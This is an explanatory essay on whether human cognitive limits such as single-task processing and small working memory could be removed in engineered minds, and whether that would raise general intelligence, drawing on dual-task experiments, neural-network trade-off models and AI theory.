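# Whether particular human cognitive limits can be engineered away, and whether that would raise general intelligence

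## The claim and its terms

A cognitive limit is a ceiling on what a mind can do that shows up across many tasks. Psychologists can measure several in humans. People can do only one demanding task at a time and hold only a few items in mind. They forget much of what they learn, think slowly compared with electronics, and reason with systematic biases. These limits apply widely. For example, a person can keep only a handful of unrelated words in mind in any language. Not knowing Portuguese is a gap in knowledge rather than a cognitive limit, because study can fill it.

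Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have long asked whether an engineer could build a mind that lacks such limits, and how much more that mind could do. A common answer is that it could do a great deal more. The argument for that answer has four premises:

1. Particular human limits are accidents, either of evolution or of the nerve tissue in the brain.
2. A designed mind can lack them.
3. These limits hold down general ability, and not only performance on the tasks where psychologists measure them.
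4. Lifting them therefore brings large gains in general ability.

The last premise requires more than the one before it, because removing one limit on ability gains very little if another sits just above it. Nor does removing a limit guarantee any general ability. People are slow and unreliable at mental arithmetic, and this may well be an accident of how brains work. A pocket calculator does not have this problem, but it has no general ability, so showing that a machine lacks some human weakness is not enough. The following sections test each premise, taking the limits one at a time before turning to general ability.

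### An early version of the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave an early version of the claim in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002, published in print in 2007). He starts by arguing that natural selection favours a change only if it helps immediately, so it can hardly ever make two changes that help together but do harm separately. Human programmers routinely make coordinated changes, including refactoring, which means reorganising a working program without altering what it does. Yudkowsky writes that evolution "never refactors its code".

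His example is the genetic code, which maps 64 three-letter "words" of DNA onto only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. The spare words could stand for new amino acids, allowing new proteins. But reassigning even one of them would wreck almost everything in a complex organism, unless millions of other changes happened at the same time.

On this account, the human mind has a similar history. Deliberate reasoning came last, on top of much older systems, and by Yudkowsky's figures modern humans have existed for only 50,000 to 100,000 years. He thought evolution could adjust quantities in that time, but could hardly build complex new machinery or adapt the older systems to deliberate reasoning. It is therefore reasonable to expect flaws in the mind's overall design, but this does not tell us which features are flaws. The small size of working memory (the store of information that a mind keeps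 active during a task) might be one, or it might be a necessary tradeoff for something useful.

Yudkowsky then listed what ordinary computer programs already did better than people. They repeat tasks without getting bored. They carry out long, complicated procedures without the errors people make when they are distracted or their short-term memory overflows. They perform simple sequential steps far faster than neurons, which he said send about 200 signals a second. Their makers can also reconfigure them completely, which nobody can do to a brain.

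He warned that these advantages "will not necessarily carry over to real AI", because a real AI is no more a computer program than a human being is a cell, and what matters happens at a higher level of organisation. Early language models support his point. They made mistakes in long multiplication even though the chips they ran on performed billions of multiplications a second.

A second warning in the same paper concerns whether a limit is an accident. Yudkowsky expected designers to simplify the human design, but wanted them to do so with some anxiety, in case they left out something important. For instance, evidence from brain damage suggests that the tissue used for face recognition, which an AI might seem able to do without, also helps people acquire very fine visual expertise of other kinds. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, goes further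 and traces much of what is distinctive in human intelligence to limits of time, computation and communication.

Yudkowsky's list for minds in general, as opposed to ordinary programs, was longer and more tentative. Such a mind might have a sense for computer code, as people have a sense of sight. It might inspect how it forms memories or allocates attention, absorb new hardware, exchange thoughts and skills directly with other minds, or run its routine thinking at machine speed. It might also lack drives that suited our ancestors but now get in our way, and it might improve its own design. He also saw advantages in the human brain, which in 2002 had far more raw computing power than any supercomputer and was, as he put it, proven software.

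### Sotala's classification

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), Kaj Sotala defines a digital mind as any mind that runs on a computer, whether engineers design it from scratch or copy it from a human brain. He sorts the possible advantages of such minds into four groups.

Hardware advantages are faster processing, more parallel processing, and more memory. Self-improvement advantages include better algorithms, new mental modules for particular kinds of problem, and a motivational system that the mind can edit to avoid boredom or burnout. Co-operative advantages come from copying, since copies of one mind could share a goal without free-riding, communicate with few misunderstandings, and pass on skills the way people share files.

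The remaining group, human handicaps, is closest to the first premise of the argument. Sotala distinguishes three kinds. Some biases come from limited computation or from assumptions that no longer fit the world. For example, people asked how much a company will grow over the next five years tend to answer an easier question, how fast it has grown so far. Other biases come from treating every mind as a human one, which leads people to mispredict nonhuman minds. And some reasoning may serve social ends, as when people overrate their own prospects because confidence wins allies. As evidence that limited computation causes at least some of these biases, Sotala cites the finding that people with higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias. That correlation would also appear if something else, such as education, both raised general intelligence and reduced these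 biases.

Sotala was careful about how much the list could deliver. Most of the advantages depend on better hardware or on minds being easy to understand and modify. If intelligence turns out to be a large collection of special tricks, improving it could be slow work. Even more hardware may help less than it seems, for a reason that computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. If a fraction $f$ of a job can run in parallel, then $n$ processors finish the whole job faster by a factor of

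$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}.$$

A bottleneck is a component that limits the output of a whole system, however much the other components improve. For example, if nine tenths of a job can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it only about ten times faster, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before.

Nick Bostrom most plainly links lifting particular limits to large general gains in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He compares neurons at 200 cycles a second with microprocessors at about two billion, a gap of seven orders of magnitude. He notes that human working memory holds no more than four or five chunks of information, and suggests that a larger one might let a mind grasp intuitively what people can only work out by plodding calculation. He expects large effects because fairly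 minor changes in brain volume and wiring separate humans from other apes, yet the difference in achievement is enormous, and computers allow much greater changes.

The comparison with apes shows that some package of changes to a brain can have very broad effects, but not which of those changes produced them. Human brains are about three and a half times the size of chimpanzee brains but only a fifth the size of a sperm whale's, so size alone cannot explain the effects. Because wiring changed along with volume, the comparison is weak evidence of what would happen if one limit were removed and everything else stayed the same.

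### Removing, bypassing and relocating a limit

Saying that a machine "lacks" a human limit can mean several things. Removing a limit means changing the mechanism that causes it, as a surgeon does by replacing a patient's clouded lens. A designer can do the same in advance by leaving the mechanism out.

Bypassing a limit means getting the result another way, without changing the mechanism that causes the limit. A shopper who writes a list has no better memory than before but still comes home with everything. Relocating a limit means lifting it in one place and then meeting a similar one elsewhere. If a restaurant with a slow kitchen hires more cooks, plates may pile up at the counter because there are too few waiters to carry them.

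Taking the aid away and testing again distinguishes a bypass from a removal. Without the list, the shopper forgets as before, while the patient's new lens stays in place. Relocation is harder to detect because the improved part really does work better. The kitchen is faster, and only the number of diners served per evening shows that little has changed.

For someone who only wants a result, an easy and reliable bypass is as good as removing the limit. But bypasses usually have drawbacks. Notes, for example, take time to write and consult, and the writer has to know beforehand what will matter. A bypass may also work for only one task, as a shopping list doesn't help someone follow a complicated argument. Whether lifting a limit raises general ability therefore depends partly on how it was lifted.

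### Two meanings of general intelligence

"General ability" also needs defining, because researchers use "general intelligence" in two senses. The first is about success. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) summarized what psychologists' definitions have in common: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, including a person, a dog or a program.

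Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter also gave the idea a mathematical form. An environment $\mu$ sends the agent $\pi$ observations and rewards, and the agent responds with actions. The value $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The agent's intelligence is then a weighted sum over all environments that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

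Here $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. Nobody can calculate this sum exactly, but it makes the concept clear. It has no separate term for memory, speed or any other faculty. By this measure, a limit matters only as far as it lowers the agent's success, and strength in one faculty may make up for weakness in another.

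The second sense comes from mental testing. Charles Spearman found in the early twentieth century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The g factor is the statistical factor that summarises these positive correlations. The finding is robust. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that the g factors from two quite different sets of tests correlate highly, though the cause of the pattern is still unclear.

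A result about one of these need not hold for the other, because the g factor describes differences between people. If every adult could hold exactly four items in mind, working memory would explain none of the differences in test scores, because it would not vary. It might still limit everyone, and doubling it might help with almost everything. Similarly, if a drug made everyone reason better by the same amount, people would reach more of their goals, but the correlations between tests could stay the same. The average IQ would return to 100 once testers updated their norms, because IQ compares each person with a group.

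The inference also fails in the other direction. Some intelligence tests include memory and calculation tasks, which help to distinguish between people. Legg and Hutter point out that these tasks are trivial for a machine and reveal nothing about its intelligence. Yudkowsky made the more general point that AI research is about the complex machinery all healthy people share, and that the differences between people are a thin layer on top of it.

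Measuring an agent's success also doesn't show how widely that success is spread. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues therefore separate capability from generality in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021). They plot an agent's success rate against problem difficulty and define capability as the area under the curve. An agent is fully general if it solves every kind of problem up to some level of difficulty and fails only above it.

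They illustrate this with two agents that have the same average score, 0.625. One consistently solves the easy problems and fails on the hard ones. The other solves some problems and fails others at every level of difficulty, and gets every problem in one domain wrong. The first is more general, a difference the average doesn't show. In one of their real comparisons, on letter-series puzzles, a program had higher capability but lower generality than a human subject. Lifting a limit could thus raise a machine's total score substantially while leaving it unable to solve problems in whole areas.

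### Language models, context windows and attention

Most current AI systems are built around a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, which it produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model can draw on information from two places. One is its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* calls the knowledge in them parametric memory. The other is the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of its developer guide, defines this as all the text a model can consult while generating a response, including the response itself, and likens it to a working memory. According to The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks*, the window of Claude Fable 5.2, released by Anthropic in November 2026, holds a million tokens. That is the length of several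 long novels, while a person can hold four or five chunks in working memory. But the two figures do not measure the same thing, and Anthropic cautions that more context "isn't automatically better".

As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems do expert-level work in programming, mathematics and science. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The strongest systems' abilities are still uneven, however. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

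Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer, and its central operation has the unhelpful name of "attention". It is really a weighted look-up over earlier text. Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024), in *From Cognition to Computation*, explain it with the standard formula:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens before it to get a relevance score for each. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, keeps them in a range that suits training. The softmax function then turns them into positive weights that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model adds up the values in those proportions, which produces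 a blend dominated by the most relevant ones. A transformer runs many copies of this process in parallel.

Human attention also selects, but it differs from a transformer's attention in other ways. Zhao and colleagues stress that people select because they cannot process everything. In one experiment, participants counted basketball passes in a video, and half of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through. A transformer with enough computing power processes all of its input in parallel. People also direct their attention on purpose, and a loud noise can capture it against their will. What a transformer learned in training and its input text determine its attention weights, although that text may include an instruction about what to look for.

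Transformers may also have a limit of this kind. Their attention weights must add up to one, so more weight for one token means less for the rest. *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, a 2024 paper, examined small transformers on the N-back task, in which the model must judge whether the current item matches the one that came N steps earlier. The models needed attention to do the task well, but attention also limited how much they could handle, so accuracy fell as N grew. These models were very simplified, and the paper advises against comparing them directly with full-sized ones.

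## Why people can do only one demanding task at a time

People can walk and talk at the same time, but they can't plan a grocery list while doing long multiplication in their heads. The same limit appears in the laboratory with tasks so simple that each takes less than a second, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

### The delayed second response

*Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviews six decades of experiments on an effect that Telford first demonstrated in 1931. In a typical experiment, a participant hears a tone and says whether it is high or low, and also sees a letter and presses a key to identify it. The experimenter varies the gap between the tone and the letter, often from about 50 milliseconds to a second.

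When the gap between the two signals is long, people respond to both at their normal speed. As the gap shrinks, the first response often stays just as fast, but the second takes longer and longer. Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001), in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, put the delay for simple tasks like these at more than 200 milliseconds. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period, after the brief period when a neuron that has just fired does not respond to normal stimulation.

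The delay appears when people respond with a hand and their voice, a hand and a foot, or a hand and their eyes, and when they hear one signal and see the other, so a shortage of hands or ears does not explain it. It also persists when the gap between the signals is the same on every trial, so surprise does not explain it either. The delay nearly disappears when people can ignore the first signal.

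The best-known explanation is a central bottleneck. As *Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts* (2026) describes it, each task has three stages: perceiving the signal, selecting a response and carrying it out. The mind can select only one response at a time, while the other stages of the two tasks can overlap. Let $P$, $S$ and $E$ be the times that perception, selection and execution take, with a subscript for the task, and let $g$ be the gap between the signals. The second selection has to wait for its own perception stage and for the first selection, so the second response time is

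$$RT_2 = \max(P_2,\; P_1 + S_1 - g) + S_2 + E_2.$$

Suppose that in each of two tasks perception takes 100 milliseconds, selection 200 and execution 100, so that either task alone takes 400 milliseconds. If the second stimulus appears 50 milliseconds after the first, the second response takes 550 milliseconds, a delay of 150. If the gap is 200 milliseconds, there is no delay. At shorter gaps, each millisecond taken off the gap adds a millisecond to the second response time. Experiments often find an increase close to this.

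Pashler compares the bottleneck to a bank with one teller, which leads to predictions that researchers have tested:

- A customer who counts her money after leaving the window holds nobody up. When Pashler and Christian made the first response a sequence of three keypresses instead of one, it took about 489 milliseconds longer to finish, but the second response came only 64 milliseconds later.
- A customer who fills out his slip slowly while waiting in line loses no time. Making the second signal fainter, and so slower to perceive, had a smaller effect when the gap was short.
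- A customer who spends longer at the window always leaves later. McCann and Johnston scrambled the rule that matched shapes to keys in the second task, which made selection harder. This added about 60 milliseconds at every gap.

Other experiments showed that retrieving a memory is held up by the same bottleneck, while recognising a familiar object is not. Together, these experiments are strong evidence that a central stage of processing handles one task at a time, at least in people with modest practice. The cause is less clear. The mind might have only one device for selecting responses, two selections might inhibit each other, or people might choose to take the tasks in turn. The question remains open, and *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* (2025) presents the fixed-bottleneck account alongside theories that treat the bottleneck as a strategy.

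### Conflict between tasks that share representations

Musslick and Cohen (2021), in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, doubt that the brain has anything like a computer's single processor. The brain combines hundreds of visual features into an object at once, so a shortage of processing power is unlikely to explain why people fail at two simple tasks done at the same time. Their explanation is that tasks share representations, the patterns of neural activity that stand for things such as a colour or a word. A group of neurons can hold only one pattern at a time, so two tasks that need the same group for different things disturb each other, which psychologists call interference.

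Cognitive control is the ability to direct processing towards a chosen task despite habit or distraction. In the bottleneck account, people must do one thing at a time because control has a limited capacity. Musslick and Cohen argue instead that tasks conflict because they share representations, and that control avoids these conflicts by running one task at a time. The psychological refractory period would then occur because control delays the second task so that activity left over from the first cannot disrupt it.

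Their example builds on the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a printed colour word. Imagine a small network with three layers. The bottom layer has units for ink colours and units for written words. The middle layer holds the internal codes for colours and for words, and the top layer has units for speech and for hand movements. Three tasks connect them:

| Task | Input | Response |
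|---|---|---|
| Colour naming | ink colour | speech |
| Word reading | written word | speech |
| Word pointing | written word | hand movement |

When the network receives the word GREEN in red ink, the colour-naming pathway leads to "red" and the word-reading pathway leads to "green", and both end at the same speech units. People name the ink colour more slowly and make more errors than when the word and the ink match. Control reduces the word's influence by strengthening the colour pathway.

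Colour naming and word pointing, in which a hand movement indicates the word, can conflict even though they have different inputs and different responses. The network can learn word pointing quickly by connecting its existing word code to the hand. But that code is still connected to speech, so activating it to indicate the word "green" also sends "green" to the speech units, which interferes with naming the colour red. The network can instead build a separate word code that connects only to the hand. This takes more training but allows both tasks to run together.

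This may explain why speaking in response to a tone interferes with pressing a key in response to a letter, although the two tasks seem to have nothing in common. Anyone who can press a key for a letter can also say the letter aloud, and that third task connects the letter to the voice.

An account like this risks explaining too much, because a theorist can propose a new shared resource whenever two tasks interfere. Meyer and Kieras criticized similar earlier theories for this. Musslick and Cohen answer that researchers can measure sharing separately, by checking how similar the patterns of activity are for the two tasks. They predict that the amount of sharing will determine both how badly people do two tasks together and how much they lose by switching between them. In 2021 they knew of no direct test of this prediction.

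Concentrating hard on one task also makes it harder to switch to another, because the more strongly control activates a task, the longer that activity lingers. In simulations, the best amount of control fell as switches became more frequent. Dopamine and noradrenaline, which stimulant drugs act on, help regulate the balance between focusing and switching. A mind engineered for unbreakable focus might therefore be slow to notice when it should switch tasks.

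### Faster learning at the price of parallel work

Brains share representations between tasks, despite the trouble this causes, because sharing helps with learning. Nobody sees a bird fly and lay an egg at the same moment, so linking the two facts requires one representation of birds that is active on both occasions. Machine-learning engineers use the same principle when they train a network on several related tasks, because what it learns for one can help with the others.

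Musslick and Masís apply the idea to conversation in *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality*. A brain with a separate language area for each ear might follow two speakers at once. But people need to learn language quickly far more than they need to follow two conversations, so one shared system that learns faster may serve them better. On this view, the limit reflects a sensible tradeoff rather than an accident of evolution.

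How good the trade is depends on the circumstances, which Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, describe with a formal model. An agent faces a series of trials, each with one or more tasks, and earns one unit of reward for each correct answer. It can use shared representations, which it learns quickly but which force it to do the tasks in turn. The second task then earns $C$ less than the full reward, the third $2C$ less, and so on. Or it can use separate representations, which it learns slowly but which allow it to do everything at once for full reward. The two strategies are equally good when the cost of working in turn is

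$$C^* = \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(\alpha-1)]}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_t \mu(t) f_{\text{separate}}(t)}{\sum_t \mu(t) f_{\text{shared}}(t)}\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the number of tasks in a trial and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The function $f(t)$ is the chance of success after $t$ trials with a strategy, and $\mu(t)$ is the weight the agent gives to reward at that time. Sharing is better if the actual cost is below $C^*$.

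Sagiv and colleagues simulated an agent over 1,000 trials. Seven trials in ten had a single task, and two, three and four tasks each came up in one trial in ten. When the agent learned separate representations half as fast as shared ones and discounted later rewards slightly, sharing was the better choice unless a task lost about three quarters or more of its reward by being done second.

The result depends on how long the agent will use what it learns. If the agent values all rewards equally, the formula gives a break-even cost of about 0.4 over 1,000 trials but only about 0.03 over 10,000, because a slow start matters less over more trials. A trade-off that suits a person with limited time to learn may therefore be a bad choice for a machine that will do the same job for years.

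The model assumes that sharing speeds up learning. Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020) tested this in deep neural networks in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*. They simulated a drone flying over an ocean with whales, dolphins, orcas and boats. The drone received a camera image and a GPS position, and could use either one to report where an object was or what kind of object to expect. This made four tasks, and the drone could try two at once if they used different inputs and different outputs.

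The researchers varied how many of the network's internal units the tasks shared, from none to all. The more units the tasks shared, the faster the network learned and the worse it did two tasks at once. Even networks with no overlap made some errors when doing two tasks at once, so sharing internal units was not the only source of interference. In another experiment, the researchers varied the proportion of training spent doing two tasks at once, from none to 90 per cent. More of this practice slowed learning and produced more distinct representations. A designed system can therefore face the same trade-off as a brain.

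### Why a bigger network does not solve the problem

Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2021), in *Topological limits to the parallel processing capability of network architectures*, examined mathematically whether a large enough network could do all its tasks at once. They drew each task as a point and connected any two tasks that conflict, either directly or through a third task. The most tasks a network can do at once is the size of the largest group of points with no connections among them. In the Stroop example with a single word code, every pair of tasks conflicts, so the limit is one.

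To check this, they trained 400 small networks on 4 to 30 tasks each, and made the tasks share representations as much as possible. The best accuracy a network could reach dropped as soon as the number of simultaneous tasks exceeded the predicted limit.

This maximum grows in proportion to the size of the network, which sounds encouraging. But it applies only to the best possible selection of tasks, and the world rarely presents tasks so conveniently. Suppose instead that tasks arrive at random and that any two conflict with probability $p$. A group of $n$ tasks contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the chance that none of them conflict is roughly

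$$(1-p)^{n(n-1)/2}.$$

If one pair of tasks in five conflicts, two tasks chosen at random are compatible 80 per cent of the time. The chance that five tasks are all compatible is about 11 per cent, and for ten it is about 1 in 23,000. Enlarging the network does not improve these odds if the same fraction of pairs conflict. Petri and colleagues also considered networks in which each task conflicts with a fixed number of others, however many tasks there are. In those networks, size had only a weak effect.

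Designers have some room to improve on this. In *A graph-theoretic approach to multitasking*, Alon, Reichman and colleagues (2017) proved that more connections mean less capacity for parallel tasks in any architecture of the kind they studied, but also showed that networks with sparse, random-like connections can do comparatively well. All these results concern networks that turn an input directly into a response, whereas planning or writing an essay involves many more steps. Petri and colleagues expect more interference in deeper networks because each further step gives pathways another chance to cross.

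### What practice can change

If shared representations cause the limit, people should be able to lift it by practising two tasks together until each has its own representation. Schumacher and colleagues tried to remove the delay with this kind of practice, although they had a different theory of why it would help. Eight students said "one", "two" or "three" in response to a low, medium or high tone, and pressed one of three keys to show where a circle appeared on a screen. The tone and circle came at the same moment, both tasks had equal priority, and fast, correct answers earned money. The researchers later excluded one student for making too many errors.

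In the first session that combined the two tasks, students took 725 milliseconds to give the spoken response, compared with 604 when they did that task alone. They took 352 milliseconds to press the key, compared with 306 alone. Three sessions later, the differences had shrunk to 11 and 4 milliseconds, too small to distinguish from zero. By then each student had done each task only about 2,000 times.

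The researchers then gave the same students the traditional instructions to treat the tone as more important and always answer it first. The delay returned at short gaps. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed bottleneck, since the tasks and the people were the same, and it suggests that the delay in the classic experiment comes partly from the instructions.

These results might still fit a bottleneck, because the keypress was so easy. Practised students pressed the key in about 280 milliseconds and spoke after about 450, so they may have finished selecting the keypress before they began selecting the word, in which case the two selections never competed. To test this, Schumacher and colleagues scrambled the rule that matched positions to fingers, which made the keypress about as slow as the spoken response. After six sessions, five of eleven new students could do both tasks together with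 almost no loss. Two had moderate interference, and the other four were on average about 170 milliseconds slower with two tasks than with one.

Practice eliminated the measured delay for five participants, even though the tasks were equally hard. The other six still showed a delay, so it is unclear whether practice could eliminate it for everyone. Schumacher and colleagues suggest that some people schedule tasks more cautiously than others, but the participants with the most interference also tended to be slower at each task alone.

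None of these students later tried a pair of tasks they had not practised. According to the later studies that Musslick and Cohen review, the benefits of practice spread to similar tasks (near transfer) but not to quite different ones (far transfer). The near transfer is evidence against the idea that practice merely combines two tasks into a single "super-task", which would not help with any other pair. The lack of far transfer suggests that practice does not increase a general capacity for doing two things at once.

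Brain imaging supports the idea that practice separates representations. Musslick and Masís cite work by Garner and Dux, who found that people who trained on two tasks came to represent them more distinctly, and that the degree of separation predicted how much they improved. If this is right, practice removes the limit by changing the mechanism that causes it. But each new group of tasks requires its own training, so someone who has learned to answer tones and circles together is no closer to following two conversations.

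### Running copies in parallel

A brain with a language area for each ear would probably have to learn language twice, but an engineer can train one neural network and copy it. Each copy keeps the shared representations that made learning fast and works on a single task, so the tasks don't interfere. Copying bypasses the limit rather than removing it, because any one copy would still fail at two conflicting tasks at once.

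Ravi and colleagues mention the option of running several copies of a shared network but call it inefficient, because memory and computation grow with the number of tasks. That is a real drawback for a small device such as a drone, but separate representations also take up space. In the model that Sagiv and colleagues use, three kinds of input and three kinds of response make nine possible tasks. A network with shared representations needs three sets of internal units, one for each kind of input, while a fully separate network needs nine. At most three of the tasks can run at once, so three copies of the shared network, which also have nine sets between them, can do as much in parallel as the separate network without its slow training.

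Real copies can need even fewer resources, because computers commonly run many inputs through one stored set of weights and keep the activity for each input separate. This mainly requires duplicating the activity and the computation, not everything the network has learned. A brain can't do this, because its knowledge is stored in the same connections that carry its activity.

How much copies help depends on the work. Petri and colleagues contrast driving while listening to a conversation, where a lapse in one task need not disrupt the other, with juggling, where dropping one ball tends to make the juggler drop the rest. Copies suit the first kind of work. A hundred copies can answer a hundred unrelated letters in about the time one copy takes to answer one, but the answers are no better.

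When tasks depend on each other, the copies have to communicate. Suppose two copies each follow one side of a negotiation, and a concession on one side changes what an offer on the other is worth. Some copy then has to take in reports from both and decide what to do. If the reports compete for the same representations, that copy must deal with them in turn, so the limit now applies to deciding rather than listening. Amdahl's law also applies here, because extra copies do not speed up these joint decisions. Combining the reports also requires keeping several things in mind at once, and items that share representations conflict in a similar way.

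## Why working memory holds so few items, in people and in machines

Most people who hear a list of random digits once can repeat about seven of them. The psychologist George Miller made this figure famous in 1956 in an article on the "magical number seven". In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed a much larger body of experiments and put the limit of working memory at about four items, with a range of three to five (recounted in Kutomanov, *Instruction Capacity*, 2026).

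In one common test of working memory, people see some coloured squares for a moment. About a second later they see the display again and say whether the square in a particular place has changed colour. They make almost no mistakes with three or four squares, but their accuracy drops steeply when there are more.

Miller concluded that the limit applies to the number of familiar units, which he called chunks, and not to the amount of information. A random digit carries about 3.3 bits and an English word about 10, so seven digits carry about 23 bits and seven words about 70. Few people can keep twelve random letters in mind, but anyone who reads English can do it if the letters spell "grandparents".

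A shortage of storage is also an unlikely explanation. Someone who loses track of a fifth coloured square still remembers tens of thousands of words and a lifetime of faces. A similar limit also appears in tasks that need little memory. When people hear one tone at a time and have to say which of several reference tones it is, they can distinguish about six tones, or about 2.5 bits of information. Miller was intrigued by the resemblance but suspected a coincidence.

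### Codes that generalise make items easy to confuse

In *No Coincidence, George*, a draft whose title replies to George Miller, Frankland, Webb and colleagues argue that these limits have a common cause in the way the mind represents things it has never encountered.

Suppose every object has five features, such as colour, shape, size, texture and position, and each feature can take ten values. A mind could learn a separate code for every possible object, but it would need $10^5 = 100{,}000$ codes. It could instead learn one code for each value of each feature, which takes only 50, and represent an object by combining five of them. This second scheme, called a compositional code, is much faster to learn and can represent a purple triangle the first time one appears.

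A code can also help by giving similar things similar representations. If the code for orange resembles the code for red, a person who has learned that red berries are poisonous will be wary of orange ones too.

Holding several items in mind at once causes two problems. The first is that a red square and a green triangle activate the codes for red, green, square and triangle, but so do a green square and a red triangle. The mind therefore needs a way to record which colour goes with which shape, and psychologists call this the binding problem. The second is that similar colours have similar codes, so a little noise is enough to turn red into orange.

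Frankland and colleagues use information theory to show how quickly the margin for error shrinks when similar items have similar codes. If 1,000 items each have a random code of 1,000 ones and zeros, any two codes differ in about 500 places, so noise would have to change hundreds of digits before one item was mistaken for another. If the codes instead lie evenly along a line, each differs from its neighbour in only one place, so one wrong digit is enough to confuse the two items.

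They describe this as a trade-off between two kinds of error. For decoding error, any answer except the exact item is a failure, so mistaking red for orange is as bad as mistaking it for blue. Generalisation error depends on how far off the answer is, so orange is much better than blue. To keep decoding error low, the codes for different items should be far apart, but to keep generalisation error low, similar items should have similar codes. With codes of a fixed length, a mind cannot fully achieve both.

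To find out how much this matters, Frankland and colleagues simulated a world with two features, such as colour and position, and 256 values for each. These 512 values combine into 65,536 possible items. A simulated agent did two tests. In one, it judged which of two items was more similar to a third, which requires generalisation. In the other, it was given one feature of an item from a set and had to report the other.

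When the codes had almost no similarity structure, the agent could pick out one item among 256, or 8 bits. When the codes had enough structure for good generalisation, its performance fell to at most about 3 bits, enough to tell eight items apart, however many items were in the set. The agent's codes already linked the two features of each item, so solving the binding problem did not remove the limit.

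A more detailed neural network, with codes based on measurements of human eyesight and colour discrimination, remembered three or four coloured squares almost perfectly. With more squares, its accuracy fell much as people's does. The same network reached about 2.5 bits on tones.

The theory also explains why long-term memory can be so large. Repeated experience gives the mind time to build a dedicated code, far from other codes, for a familiar thing such as a word or a friend's face. A chunk is an item with such a code. A new combination of features has no dedicated code, so the mind must assemble a temporary one from shared parts.

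In language, the similarity of items can matter more than their number. Hardly anyone can follow the sentence "the mouse the cat the dog bit chased hid" at first hearing, although it has only three nouns and three verbs. The nouns play almost identical roles, and listeners have to keep all three separate until they hear the verbs.

The strongest part of the proposal is that it applies to machines as well. Frankland and colleagues state it as a law,

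$$R^k \times P \propto c.$$

Here $R$ is representational efficiency, the number of states of the world that a code of a given length can represent, and $P$ is processing efficiency, the number of independent items the system can handle at once. The constants $k$ and $c$ describe the system. They write that the trade-off sets bounds "within which any system (whether biological or artificial) must operate". The more recent abstract of *No Coincidence, George* calls the tension only a potential explanation of these limits.

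Other theories fit much of the same human data, so the fit does not prove that this theory is right. An influential rival theory holds that people divide a limited amount of precision among the items in mind, perhaps because precise signals require more energy from the brain. Frankland and colleagues regard the two ideas as compatible. The law assumes a fixed code length. An engineer who can use longer codes can reduce decoding error without giving up generalisation, so the law does not imply that a machine is limited to seven items.

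### An exact version of the trade-off

Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, worked out the trade-off exactly for a simple case. Their model treats two things as similar if they are closer than some threshold, and as unrelated otherwise. Let $b$ be the fraction of all possible things that count as similar to a given one. When the model holds two items, and things are spread evenly over the space, its chances of success are

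$$p_S = \tfrac{1}{2} + b - b^2, \qquad p_I = 1 - \tfrac{b}{2}.$$

The first is the chance of correctly saying which item is closer to a new one, and it measures generalisation. The second is the chance of recognising an item the model has already seen. If $b$ is close to zero, recognition is perfect but generalisation is no better than guessing. Generalisation is best when $b$ is one half, when both chances are 75 per cent.

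With $n$ items in mind, the chance of recognising the right one is

$$p_I = \frac{1-(1-b)^n}{nb}.$$

The formula gives these results for a code with a narrow range of similarity and one with a broad range:

| Items held at once | Narrow range ($b = 0.1$) | Broad range ($b = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 75% |
| 4 | 86% | 47% |
| 8 | 71% | 25% |

In the right-hand column, doubling the number of items soon halves the chance of success. About half of the other items look like matches, so the model has to guess among more candidates as the number of items grows. The narrow code does much better, but with two items it generalises correctly only 59 per cent of the time.

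Nurisso and colleagues found the same trade-off in a network that classified photographs of birds. The more they trained it to judge which species were closely related, the worse it became at identifying the species. They also asked three small language models which of two people had been born closer to a given year. The models' answers became unreliable when the year was more than about 70 or 80 years from both births. This result supports the assumption that similarity becomes indistinguishable from noise at a distance, but does not test the trade-off.

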